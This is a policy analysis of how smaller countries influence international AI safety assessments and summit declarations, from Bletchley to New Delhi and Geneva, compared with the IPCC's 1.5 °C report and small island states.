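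The headings stayed the same while their contents shrank. The January 2025 edition had 13 risk topics, and the 2026 edition has eight.

| Group | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content; manipulation of opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks | Criminal use of AI content; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
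| Systemic risks | Jobs; research and development divide; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Jobs; human autonomy |

The updates of late 2025 had already concentrated on the frontier. Bengio started them because he thought the field was moving too quickly for one publication a year. In the October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), 18 writers covered new capabilities and their consequences for biological risks, cyber security and the oversight of AI. But the writers also warned that most tests of AI models are in English only and may overstate how well the models work in other languages. The November update, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), covered technical safeguards and companies' safety frameworks.

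### The research divide

The report's coverage of the gap in AI research and development between rich and poor countries is the best test of whether it covers what poorer countries press for. The interim report gave this "global AI divide" about one page. In a closing note, Bengio said the next edition should treat it in more detail, and the January 2025 edition gave it four pages.

That section treats the divide as a risk in itself. Of the notable general-purpose models released in 2023, 56% came from the United States. A top-end AI chip cost $20,000 to $30,000, and developers typically used thousands or tens of thousands of them to train a leading model. Researchers in poorer countries therefore tend to rely on models others have released for download, which often handle non-Western languages less accurately. The section also describes "ghost work", the poorly protected labour of people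 who sort and label training data, some of whom suffer trauma from graphic material. Bengio's team found that efforts to close the divide had not succeeded and that there was little evidence about what would work.

The 2026 edition has no such section. Bengio and colleagues say in a footnote that their scope is narrower than before, and they list bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what they left out, but they do not mention the research divide there. The edition still includes some related facts, such as an estimate that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, compared with over half in some countries.

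In the 2026 edition, the fullest statement of the developing countries' position is in a foreword by India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, who called fair access to computing power and data "essential". India supplied the foreword as host of the next summit, but had no visible influence over the chapters. Although Vaishnaw wrote that the edition reviews the concentration of power, the table of contents has no section on it.

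Smaller countries may have prompted the 2025 expansion. Bengio credited the panel with helping to shape the interim report's scope, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had good reason to ask for more on the divide. But he did not say who had asked, and the secretariat has not published the panel's comments. The report dropped those four pages a year later.

### Evidence of use

An assessment can also have influence when others borrow from it. Participants in a dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised in August 2026 discussed SB 53, the California law that requires AI developers to report safety incidents. Its reporting provisions cover four categories of risk and draw on the international report and a state study. Participants also saw different forums' views of AI risks converging, partly because of the international report and the UN panel's first report.

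Some participants went further and said that the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law, where they guide work on tracking risks. The speakers were anonymous, and the published summary does not name a law or quote an article, so nobody can compare the Chinese wording with the report's, and the claim should count as hearsay. It seems possible, because China has had a nominee on the panel since the start and two Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are senior advisers. It would also be an impressive result, since China and California have little else in common in how they regulate technology. But even a close match would leave some doubt about the report's influence, because the three categories are general enough for Chinese officials to have arrived at them on their own.

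Both examples come from places with large AI industries. A better sign that the report works as a shared risk assessment would be a smaller government using it to decide what to test or regulate. Some may well do so, but no such case is as well known as California's.

### Whose agenda is it?

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues in general terms that the concentration of money and technology lets a few countries dominate how AI standards are set. The safety report is clearly open to this criticism. Britain commissioned it and helps to run it, most of its writers work in a few rich countries, and its scope has moved towards the frontier risks that Rishi Sunak wanted the Bletchley summit to discuss.

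Bengio and colleagues have two replies. One is that they are independent, because the British government agreed from the outset that the scientists should control the content. This is a good answer to the suspicion that governments interfere with the findings, and nothing in the published record suggests that they have. If Washington objected to the 2026 text, which nobody has confirmed, the writers did not give way. But the scientists' independence in writing the report does not show that they chose its subject. They justify their focus on frontier AI by citing the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had negotiated with its guests. They acknowledge that the Declaration also recognised human rights, fairness and privacy, but they leave those subjects to others.

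Their other reply is that the UN's new scientific panel can consider the broader effects of AI. They narrowed the report's scope "following extensive consultation", partly to complement that panel. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) had already noted that many researchers wanted Bengio's report to keep to the risks of advanced AI, and it cited a proposal for the UN panel to cover benefits as well as risks so that more states would take part. A reasonable argument for this division is that evidence about frontier risks is thin and changes quickly, so a specialist team can add more there than on subjects that development agencies already study. Frontier risks also matter to poorer countries. A government with no cyber incident team needs to know about AI-assisted attacks at least as much as Britain does.

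The division has drawbacks, though. The narrower edition appeared in February 2026 and the UN panel's first report only in July, so for five months neither offered up-to-date coverage of the research divide. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, which makes overlap easier to avoid but leaves governments with two accounts of AI risk that are less independent of each other than they look.

The criticism is strongest on authorship, because the division of labour does not justify the choice of writers. A report confined to frontier risks could still have writers in Nairobi, São Paulo or Bangalore. Under the 2024 rules, the chair could have appointed them without asking any government.

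## Paris and New Delhi: open attendance and disputed declarations

France and India hosted the next two summits and admitted far more people than Britain had. Fifty-eight countries endorsed the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, about twice as many as at Bletchley, and 90 endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. Over the same period, the declarations included less and less about the dangers of AI, ending with much less than at the start. The surviving drafts suggest that the hosts had more to do with this change than the growing number of guests did.

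### Who came to Paris

France held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. It invited 90 countries, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, while participants came from more than 100, according to the summit's own statement. Both figures may be right, because companies, researchers and campaigners could come from countries whose governments France had not invited. *France's AI Action Summit*, published by CSIS, puts attendance at more than 1,000 people, including several dozen heads of state.

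India co-chaired the Paris summit with France. The Atlantic Council traces this to the two countries' 25-year strategic partnership, a 2023 agreement on digital cooperation, and a shared interest in regulating large technology companies. The role included leading a working group, which Singh and Verdier chaired for India and France over seven months and describe in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. The group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups to map the areas where AI needs governing. It included about as many states as attended Bletchley, so most of the governments that France invited to the summit had no part in it.

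The Paris summit launched Current AI, a platform for public-interest AI with $400 million behind it. Its founding members included Chile, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. This shows that some smaller countries took part in one of the summit's projects, but not that they influenced what the declaration says about risk.

### Counting the Paris endorsements

Published counts of the endorsers range from 57 to 73, mostly because people counted different things. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the copy that the French president's press office issued on the last day, has 73 numbered entries. The first 58 are states, but Estonia appears twice, which leaves 57, the figure that Tasioulas, Cofone and Green give in *Expert Comment*. The last nine are bodies such as the AI company Hugging Face and a European consumer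 organisation.

A later copy from the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) removes the duplicate entry for Estonia and adds Cambodia, which makes 58 countries. With the EU and the African Union Commission, the total is 60. CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64 signatories, which matches the Élysée's list counted through its last international organisation. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that the Élysée said more countries might still sign. The best count of countries is 58, including the Vatican, which is not a UN member.

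### The American and British refusals

The United States and the United Kingdom did not endorse the Paris declaration, although China did. According to CSIS, the United States reportedly refused because it disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateral bodies and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

The American vice-president's speech in Paris shows a general attitude to regulation but does not explain the American position on the summit's declaration. Vance (2025), in *Remarks*, told the summit that he had not come to discuss AI safety: "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." He warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry" and criticised the EU's rules for online platforms. These complaints hardly apply to the declaration, which contained very little about safety and created no regulation. The reported objections to its language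 on diversity and multilateralism are more convincing.

For months, Britain gave the same public reasons for not signing the Paris declaration. In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Vallance (2025) said the text lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Twycross (2025), another minister, repeated these reasons in a letter that July and added that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. A Downing Street spokesman denied that Britain was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*.

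The explanation looks weaker because, a year later, Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has nothing on national security and never uses the word "governance". The United States endorsed it too. British ministers may have lowered their expectations of summit texts, but both decisions are also consistent with a government that did not want to oppose Washington. Transformer's *Leaked*, an article published a week before the Paris summit, quotes a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute who thought Britain should "strongly consider" refusing if the United States refused. There is no evidence that ministers took his advice.

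### New Delhi and its 600,000 participants

India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. It was the first in the series held in the Global South and the first not limited to invited guests, though governments still took part at India's invitation. The final list of endorsers includes Bangladesh, Bhutan, China, Myanmar and Nepal, but not Pakistan. The list does not show whether India invited Pakistan.

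*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives the number of recorded participants as 600,000 in New Delhi and just over 1,000 in Paris. The two figures measure different things. The New Delhi figure amounts to more than 6,000 people for each endorsing government, so most were presumably not delegates but members of the public visiting a week-long event with an exhibition attached. Some may have been counted on several days. The figure shows public interest in AI and India's willingness to admit the public, but it doesn't measure how many governments took part in the talks.

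NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026) reported that at least 20 heads of state and government attended the New Delhi summit, including the presidents of France and Brazil. Attendees told NBC that far more people could get in than at earlier summits, but that fewer of the leaders who make policy were there.

India set up the working groups that prepared the summit, along with expert groups and a programme of accredited events beforehand. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted". The declaration is arranged under India's seven themes, such as human capital and energy efficiency. It does not name the groups' co-chairs or members, so readers cannot trace a passage to the governments that worked on it.

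### Who endorsed the New Delhi declaration

The official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list includes China and the United States, as well as Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

The number of endorsers also grew after the New Delhi meeting. India announced 88 at the close, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The copy on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 89. Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala appear only in the final version.

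| UN regional group | UN members | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 9 | 11 | 24 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 13 | 21 | 25 |
| Not a UN member (Vatican) | – | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total countries | 193 | 28 | 58 | 90 |

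The Paris list differs less from Bletchley's than its length suggests. It has 30 more countries, but EU members account for 21 of the 30, and the EU had already represented them at Bletchley. Paris added only two countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, and four in Africa.

Most of the growth in New Delhi's list of endorsers was in Asia, Africa, and Latin America and the Caribbean. The New Delhi declaration was the first in the series to have endorsers from the Caribbean (Cuba, Guyana, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago) or the Pacific islands (Fiji). But 42 of the 54 African states were not on the list, including Nigeria and South Africa, which had both endorsed the Paris text.

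### The American case against global governance

The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration. But Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office and led the American delegation, told the delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

He argued that governance has to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. In his view, international efforts are often "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He accused the UN's Global Dialogue of maintaining a "general atmosphere of fear". He also argued that a focus on speculative risks protects dominant companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He offered those countries American technology, loans to pay for it and technical volunteers to help install it.

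Part of this probably appealed to governments that mainly complain about a lack of access. Kratsios was right that financing and technical skills hold many of them back. But he was also promoting an export programme, and a country that runs public services on American models still needs to know how those models fail. Alanoca and Okolo make the related point that a government gains little sovereignty from buying a proprietary system it cannot audit.

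The wording of the New Delhi declaration helps explain how Washington could endorse it. The text promises to respect national sovereignty, does not mention the UN, and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The Paris text uses that word once and reaffirms support for the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue.

### Risks in the three declarations

The table compares the dangers or problems named in the three texts. The Paris column covers the declaration of February 2025, not the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026.

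| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and biotechnology | Special concern | Absent | Absent |
| Systems that do not behave as intended | Named | Absent | Absent |
| Catastrophic harm | Named | Absent | Absent |
| False or deceptive content | Named | Risks to "information integrity" | Absent |
| Bias and privacy | Named | Absent, though human rights and gender equality are listed as topics | Absent |
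| Market concentration | Absent | To be avoided | Absent |
| Energy use | Absent | New observatory | More efficient systems |
| Effects on jobs | Absent | Network of observatories | Training and reskilling |
| Unequal access to AI | One passage | A priority | The main subject |

The Paris declaration uses the word "risks" once, in reference to information integrity. It praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits but does not continue their work. In Seoul, governments had agreed to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk in time for the French summit, but the Paris text does not mention thresholds, as Transformer pointed out.

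The New Delhi declaration contains neither the word "risk" nor the word "safety". It comes closest when it says that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". It also omits human rights, which the Paris declaration still mentioned. It focuses instead on affordable computing, shared tools, skills and scientific cooperation.

Some commentators thought the change in Paris was an improvement. Tasioulas and colleagues welcomed the shift from talk of existential threats to more widely shared concerns. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* called the risks that Paris had ignored "far-fetched". This defence would be stronger if the hosts had instead described the harms that AI already causes, but the Paris text lists subjects for reflection and sets up bodies to study two of them, and the New Delhi text mostly lists voluntary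 projects. A government deciding which failures to test for would learn very little from either.

### Why the dangers disappeared

There is little direct evidence that the additional countries weakened the declarations. CSIS argues that the size of the Paris summit made consensus much harder to reach, but no known draft or statement shows a smaller country asking for a danger to be removed. The Seoul ministerial statement is evidence that wider attendance need not weaken a text, because Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed it even though it was more explicit about severe risks than the Bletchley declaration. Three countries cannot represent all those that joined later, but they show that a government without an AI industry can still be willing to discuss severe risks.

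France's priorities explain the Paris text better. Emmanuel Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity and attract investment, and he announced €109 billion in commitments. His summit envoy, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", Transformer reported. The programme also reflected these priorities. The organisers put the discussion of the new International AI Safety Report in a back room, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*.

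The timing also supports this explanation. Transformer published a draft dated 30 January whose passage on risk matches the final declaration's. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that EU governments approved the text on 6 February, four days before the summit opened. As at Bletchley, nothing ministers said at the summit could have changed the declaration's passage on risk.

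One sentence on governance did change between versions. The text circulated on 7 February, in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), says that participants had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", which was the task of the Franco-Indian working group. The final version, like the January draft, only takes note of discussions in other forums. Someone evidently did not want to give the mapping that much standing, but the documents do not show who.

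The change of government in Washington explains why the United States refused the Paris text much better than it explains what the text contained, because it came too late to have set the summit's direction. Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025. By then the French–Indian working group had been meeting for months, and EU officials had already discussed a draft on 14 January, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The Council's note does not reproduce that draft, so France may have cut something about risk in the last two weeks of January. But if France was trying to please the new administration, it did so badly, because it kept the language on diversity, sustainability and the UN.

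It is harder to judge whether India softened the New Delhi declaration to win endorsements. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces a revised draft of 10 February, more than a week before the leaders met, in which the passage on security already had its final wording. India had its own reasons to put access and development first. It also wanted a text that the United States, China and Russia would all accept, and all three did. Either motive would have led to much the same wording, so we cannot tell from the draft which one shaped it. If India did soften the text to win endorsements, the American one was probably the most important, since the United States had publicly refused the previous declaration and had much more to bargain with than Fiji or the Gambia.

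The evidence for dilution by smaller countries is therefore weak, though not zero. The two hosts who widened attendance also changed the summit's focus, and two cases are not enough to fully separate the effects of these changes. A summit open to many countries, whose host put safety first, would be a better test.

### Present, but not setting the agenda

Most of the published criticism of the two summits concerns the treatment of civil society groups. Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox", in which organisers invite these groups to speak on panels but leave them out of decisions. In Paris, the groups had places on a steering committee and in working groups, but only restricted access to the main summit. In New Delhi, the organisers kept them out altogether on the day Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and technology executives.

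Alanoca and Okolo add that the summit overlapped with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. A panel that raised several of these complaints was held in a remote room as the last session of the last day.

The hosts' account is more favourable. The Paris declaration calls the summit's approach "open, multi-stakeholder and inclusive", and France let several non-governmental bodies sign it alongside states. India could point to its public admission, its working groups and the civil society sessions on its official programme, and Hickok and colleagues credit India with making more room for researchers and campaigners from poorer countries. This is a fair answer to the charge of exclusion, but not to the complaint about power, because France and India still decided the summits' topics and who was in the room when leaders met.

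The best record of smaller governments' influence comes from the EU. The Council of the European Union's note shows that member states discussed the Paris drafts at three meetings in January 2025 and could send written comments, and that the text was revised to reflect them. EU membership thus gave Estonia, Malta and Slovenia a documented chance to change the declaration before it was final. The note does not record who asked for what, so it does not show whether any of them succeeded. No similar record has surfaced for African or Caribbean governments, even though the African Union Commission endorsed the Paris text.

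India's success in New Delhi does not replace such a record. As host, India made access to AI the summit's main subject, which poorer countries had wanted since Bletchley. But India is large and has a lot of diplomatic influence. A smaller country without the money or staff to host a summit cannot easily do the same.

### Geneva, June 2027

After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were thinking of asking for the summits to stop so that governments could concentrate on existing bodies. But Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reported that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced at the New Delhi summit that Geneva would host the next one, with the United Arab Emirates to follow in 2028. Since the series has no permanent secretariat, Switzerland can rewrite the agenda and the rules of attendance as freely as earlier hosts did.

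People outside government have already said what they want from the Geneva summit. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), which collects the views of Swiss and international participants at a preparatory event, calls for an inclusive run-up with "meaningful Global South participation" and for practical results rather than declarations alone. Alanoca and Okolo ask for help with visas, and with costs because Geneva is one of the most expensive cities in the world.

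The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office, lists two priorities: using AI for the prosperity of all, and making its use trustworthy, responsible and safe. Safety is again among a host's stated aims. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports that the Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for about forty countries at the UN Dialogue in July 2026, called for processes that are "genuinely multi-stakeholder".

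La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that Rösti also promised the Geneva summit would discuss everyone's participation in AI, including that of developing countries. This promise concerns the summit's agenda and does not guarantee any government an invitation or an early look at the draft.

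## The climate panel and the 1.5 °C report: small islands in a scientific assessment

No one can use the public record of the AI summits to trace a passage about risk to a particular smaller country. Climate science has a better-documented case. Small island states spent years asking other governments to limit global warming to 1.5 °C instead of 2 °C, and in 2015 the UN climate conference in Paris requested a scientific report on the lower limit.

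The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) wrote that report. The IPCC, which two UN agencies founded in 1988, assesses published research on climate change and does no research of its own. Under its principles (IPCC, 2013), any member state of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can take part. In every assessment cycle, three working groups of scientists each write a report, one on the physical science, one on the impacts, and one on ways to cut emissions. Each report is more than 1,000 pages long, and most ministers and journalists read only its Summary for Policymakers, which is about 30 pages.

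### From outline to approved summary

Governments have the most say at the beginning and end of the process, while scientists largely control the stages in between. The IPCC (2013) set out the sequence in an appendix to its principles.

| Stage | What governments do | What scientists do |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | Nominate people for a planning meeting, then agree the scope, outline, schedule and budget | Draft the outline at the meeting |
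| Choice of authors | Put forward names | Elected officers of each working group choose from these names and may add others |
| First draft | Receive a copy for information | Write the draft, which outside experts review |
| Second draft | Send one set of comments each | Revise the draft and reply to comments |
| Final draft of the summary | Send written comments | Revise the summary |
| Approval session | Agree every line of the summary | Check each change against the full report |
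| Full report | Accept it as a whole, without debating each line | Remain responsible for the chapters |

Two of the rules help smaller countries directly. Author teams should include at least one person from a developing country, and normally two or more. Once a report is final, the IPCC also publishes the drafts, the review comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can see what reviewers asked for, which they can't do for the International AI Safety Report. But the IPCC comments don't always show which government asked. Hughes found in *The Politics of Approval* that the published comments on a 2014 summary mostly leave out the country's name.

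### What happens when a state objects

An approval session usually lasts about a week. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, facing the authors on a podium, and go through the summary sentence by sentence. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, describes what happens next, drawing partly on her observation of panel sessions between 2014 and 2022.

When a delegate objects, the authors defend the sentence or suggest new wording. If only a few delegations still object, the chair may send them into a "huddle", an improvised talk at the back of the hall or in a corridor. A larger dispute goes to a contact group, a formal side meeting with one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Contact groups can last for days, and there are more of them towards the end of the week. Any agreement goes back to the full session, which accepts it unless someone objects.

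A state that still holds out has no formal veto. The principles require the panel to make every effort to reach consensus and, if it can't, to explain the differing views and record them on request. The record can be a footnote in the summary, but governments usually prefer the minutes of the meeting because they don't want the summary to name them. The delegations can also agree to delete the disputed passage, so a determined objector has a fair chance of getting a sentence removed.

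The authors' main protection is that the summary must match the full report. Governments cannot realistically change a sentence without the authors' consent, because the panel would face severe criticism. Authors must also record scientifically valid views that do not fit the consensus, according to slides by IPCC chair Jim Skea on the website of ENSSER, a European network of scientists (2025).

Governments can leave true findings out of the summary, and the scientists have no right to stop them, though they can refuse to say something false. In 2014, delegates fought over a graph of emissions by countries' income level and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, had worked. Several governments did not want either in the summary while they were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. The graph stayed in the underlying report but not in the summary, and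 frustrated authors suggested that the result was a summary by policymakers rather than for them. Authors can still put informal pressure on governments by threatening to resign. They did so later that year, when governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from another summary. The philosopher John Broome, who helped write that summary, recalled that the threat made delegates much more cooperative.

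De Pryck writes that most government comments make the summary clearer and that some make abstract statements more concrete. Hughes adds that approval gives developing countries a chance to challenge a framing written mainly by northern authors. Before one 2014 session, for example, China complained that the draft showed recent emissions selectively and neglected long-term trends and emissions per person. If governments could only comment, the text would be better protected, but developing countries would lose this chance.

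### How the islands got their question asked

The Alliance of Small Island States formed in 1990, before governments had negotiated a climate treaty. Several of its members, such as Tuvalu, the Maldives and the Marshall Islands, lie only a few metres above the sea. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, the alliance pressed governments to limit warming to 1.5 °C. The larger powers settled on 2 °C, but their accord called for a review by 2015 that would consider the lower limit. A year later, in Cancún, governments formally adopted both the 2 °C goal and the review.

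The review ran from 2013 to 2015. It centred on the structured expert dialogue, a series of meetings where negotiators questioned more than 70 scientists and other experts. The final report rejected the idea that warming of up to 2 °C was safe, and described 2 °C as a "defence line" that governments should try to push lower. It also acknowledged that the science on 1.5 °C was less robust. The islands could therefore argue that the 2 °C goal looked doubtful and that nobody had properly studied 1.5 °C.

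By the Paris conference in December 2015, more than 100 countries supported the 1.5 °C limit. The Marshall Islands' foreign minister, Tony de Brum, had helped build a coalition that included the European Union and, by the end, the United States. In the Paris Agreement, governments promised to keep warming well below 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. The conference invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the impacts of 1.5 °C of warming and on the emission cuts that would hold warming to that level. The IPCC accepted in April 2016.

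Hughes calls the resulting report the clearest example of the IPCC's role in creating and legitimising what governments negotiate about. She cites research showing that scientists had little interest in 1.5 °C before Paris. The invitation gave researchers a reason to model it and a deadline for publishing.

The islands meet the test of influence used here for AI summits, because their demand was on record for years before the text changed. Neither the European Union nor the United States started the campaign for 1.5 °C, but either could probably have kept the figure out of the agreement, and the islands would have struggled without their support.

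The islands also won the request for the report in the treaty talks rather than in the scientific panel. The Paris Agreement needed every government's consent, which gave the islands something to bargain with. The hosts of the AI summits could publish a declaration without the agreement of any particular small state, so a Caribbean minister at the Seoul or Paris summit would have had much less leverage.

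### The report and the refusal to welcome it

The IPCC chose 91 authors from 40 countries for its report on 1.5 °C of warming. Governments approved their summary at the panel's 48th session in October 2018, according to *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that attends the talks. The authors found that warming of 1.5 °C would destroy 70–90% of warm-water coral reefs, and 2 °C would destroy more than 99%. To stay at 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

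These findings helped the islands, but the islands could not dictate them. If the research had shown little difference between the two limits, the report would have badly damaged their case. Its findings on how quickly emissions would have to fall were also unwelcome to them. The report would have been much less useful to the islands in later negotiations if they had been able to choose its conclusions.

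The United States approved the summary but had the minutes state that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. In December 2018, at the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, the islands and many other countries wanted the conference to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. De Pryck attributes this to concern that others would use the report to demand stronger action. Saudi Arabia had an obvious economic motive, since oil and gas supply half of its GDP and 70% of its export income, according to *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (2023) by CSSN, a network of social scientists. In the end the conference welcomed only the report's "timely completion".

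The episode weakens a common argument for line-by-line approval. In 2009 Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told world leaders that their governments had "full ownership" of its latest assessment because they had approved it. In 2018 four governments distanced themselves from the 1.5 °C report within two months of going through the same procedure.

At the Glasgow climate conference in 2021, governments included the 1.5 °C report's 45% emissions cut by 2030 in their decision. Campaigners have used IPCC summaries as evidence in court. In 2025 the International Court of Justice treated the panel's reports as the best available science in an opinion on states' climate duties. The small island state of Vanuatu had led the campaign for that opinion.

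Small island states changed the question that scientists answered, and through it the language of later agreements, but they could not make larger countries burn less coal and oil. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were higher in 2024 than when the IPCC published the report. That year was also the first in which the average global temperature was more than 1.5 °C above the pre-industrial level, although the limit refers to warming over decades.

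### Who writes and who speaks

The balance of authors within the IPCC has improved. By the panel's figures, people from developing countries and the former communist economies made up 37% of the authors in the fifth assessment, 44% in the sixth and 51% in the seventh, which is under way. This category includes China, India and Brazil, so the 51% figure does not mean that half the authors come from poor or small states.

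Countries are less evenly represented among the people who draft the summaries than among those who write the chapters. According to Hughes, 14 countries supplied 60% of the people who drafted the summaries in the fifth and sixth assessments. The United States supplied 14%, and Germany and Britain 10% each. Thirteen of the 14 countries had a national among the panel's elected officers. Drafting a summary adds to an author's other work and requires confident English, which probably favours people at well-funded institutions.

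Government comments follow a similar pattern. Of the ten countries that commented most on the first draft of one of the fourth assessment's summaries, published in 2007, nine had together supplied 78% of the summary's authors. In an IPCC survey, 6 of the 19 developing and former communist countries that replied had not reviewed any products of the third or fourth assessments. Because so few countries replied, Hughes thinks the real share was probably higher. A delegation that arrives without a national review can make general remarks but will struggle to argue over a technical sentence.

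Money limits attendance too. The IPCC's trust fund, which depends on voluntary contributions, pays for travel by some authors from developing countries and one government delegate from each such country. When the full session and two contact groups meet at the same time, a lone delegate can follow only one of them, while a government that can pay for ten people can send someone to each.

The pandemic provided a rough test of whether cost was the main obstacle, because the panel had to hold approval sessions online. Bayer and colleagues (2024), in *Government participation in virtual negotiations*, compared the size of delegations and their number of interventions. More people attended when they could join from home, but larger delegations did not always speak more, partly because of time zones. Delegates from the Pacific and Latin America often had to negotiate late at night or early in the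 morning, which reduced their interventions considerably.

Counts of interventions don't show whose wording survives, so the evidence on that comes from accounts of individual sessions, which are more vivid but less systematic. De Pryck finds that a small group of countries generally dominates the discussion. Millan and Roston, in *How China, US, Norway Played Down a Critical UN Climate Document*, reported that China, the United States, Saudi Arabia and Norway significantly altered the summary the panel published in March 2023. No delegates from Africa or South America were in the room for the bargaining they describe.

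Norway was among the ten countries that commented most on the 2007 summary, although it has fewer than six million people and counts as a smaller country by the definition used here. It is a large oil and gas exporter with a well-staffed government. Its example suggests that a small population is less of a handicap than a shortage of staff and money.

### The seventh cycle and the American withdrawal

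Governments have been unable to agree since early 2024 on when to publish the seventh assessment. Under the Paris Agreement, they review their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake", and the next one ends in late 2028. One group of countries wants all three reports ready by then. Others want the reports on impacts and emission cuts published later, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October 2026 session names India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal of them.

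That session, in Addis Ababa, was the sixth in a row to end without a schedule. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options that remained at the end. The table also includes an earlier proposal from Antigua and Barbuda.

| Proposal | Physical science | Impacts | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigua and Barbuda | February 2028 | March 2028 | April 2028 |
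| Option 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| Option 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| Option 3, based on Saudi and Indian submissions | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| Option 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Antigua and Barbuda's dates would have put all three reports into the stocktake's technical phase, which ends in June 2028, but none of the remaining options would. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state called it a "travesty" that a handful of countries were delaying science the islands needed.

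The other side also appeals to fairness. India said it was concerned about the "meaningful participation" of scientists from developing countries, and Saudi Arabia cited governments' limited capacity to review several long drafts at once. The evidence on who reviews drafts partly supports this argument, and Kenya doesn't have oil exports comparable to Saudi Arabia's to defend. But Saudi Arabia would also benefit if the stocktake went ahead without a new report on cutting emissions, and its public arguments can't show which consideration matters more to it.

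Consensus helped the islands in Paris, where large countries badly wanted an agreement, but it works against them here because a government that wants delay only has to keep disagreeing. Skea said in April 2026 that the panel could publish all the reports by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the schedule before the end of 2026. They have put off the decision until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. If he was right, the countries that wanted a later date will get one.

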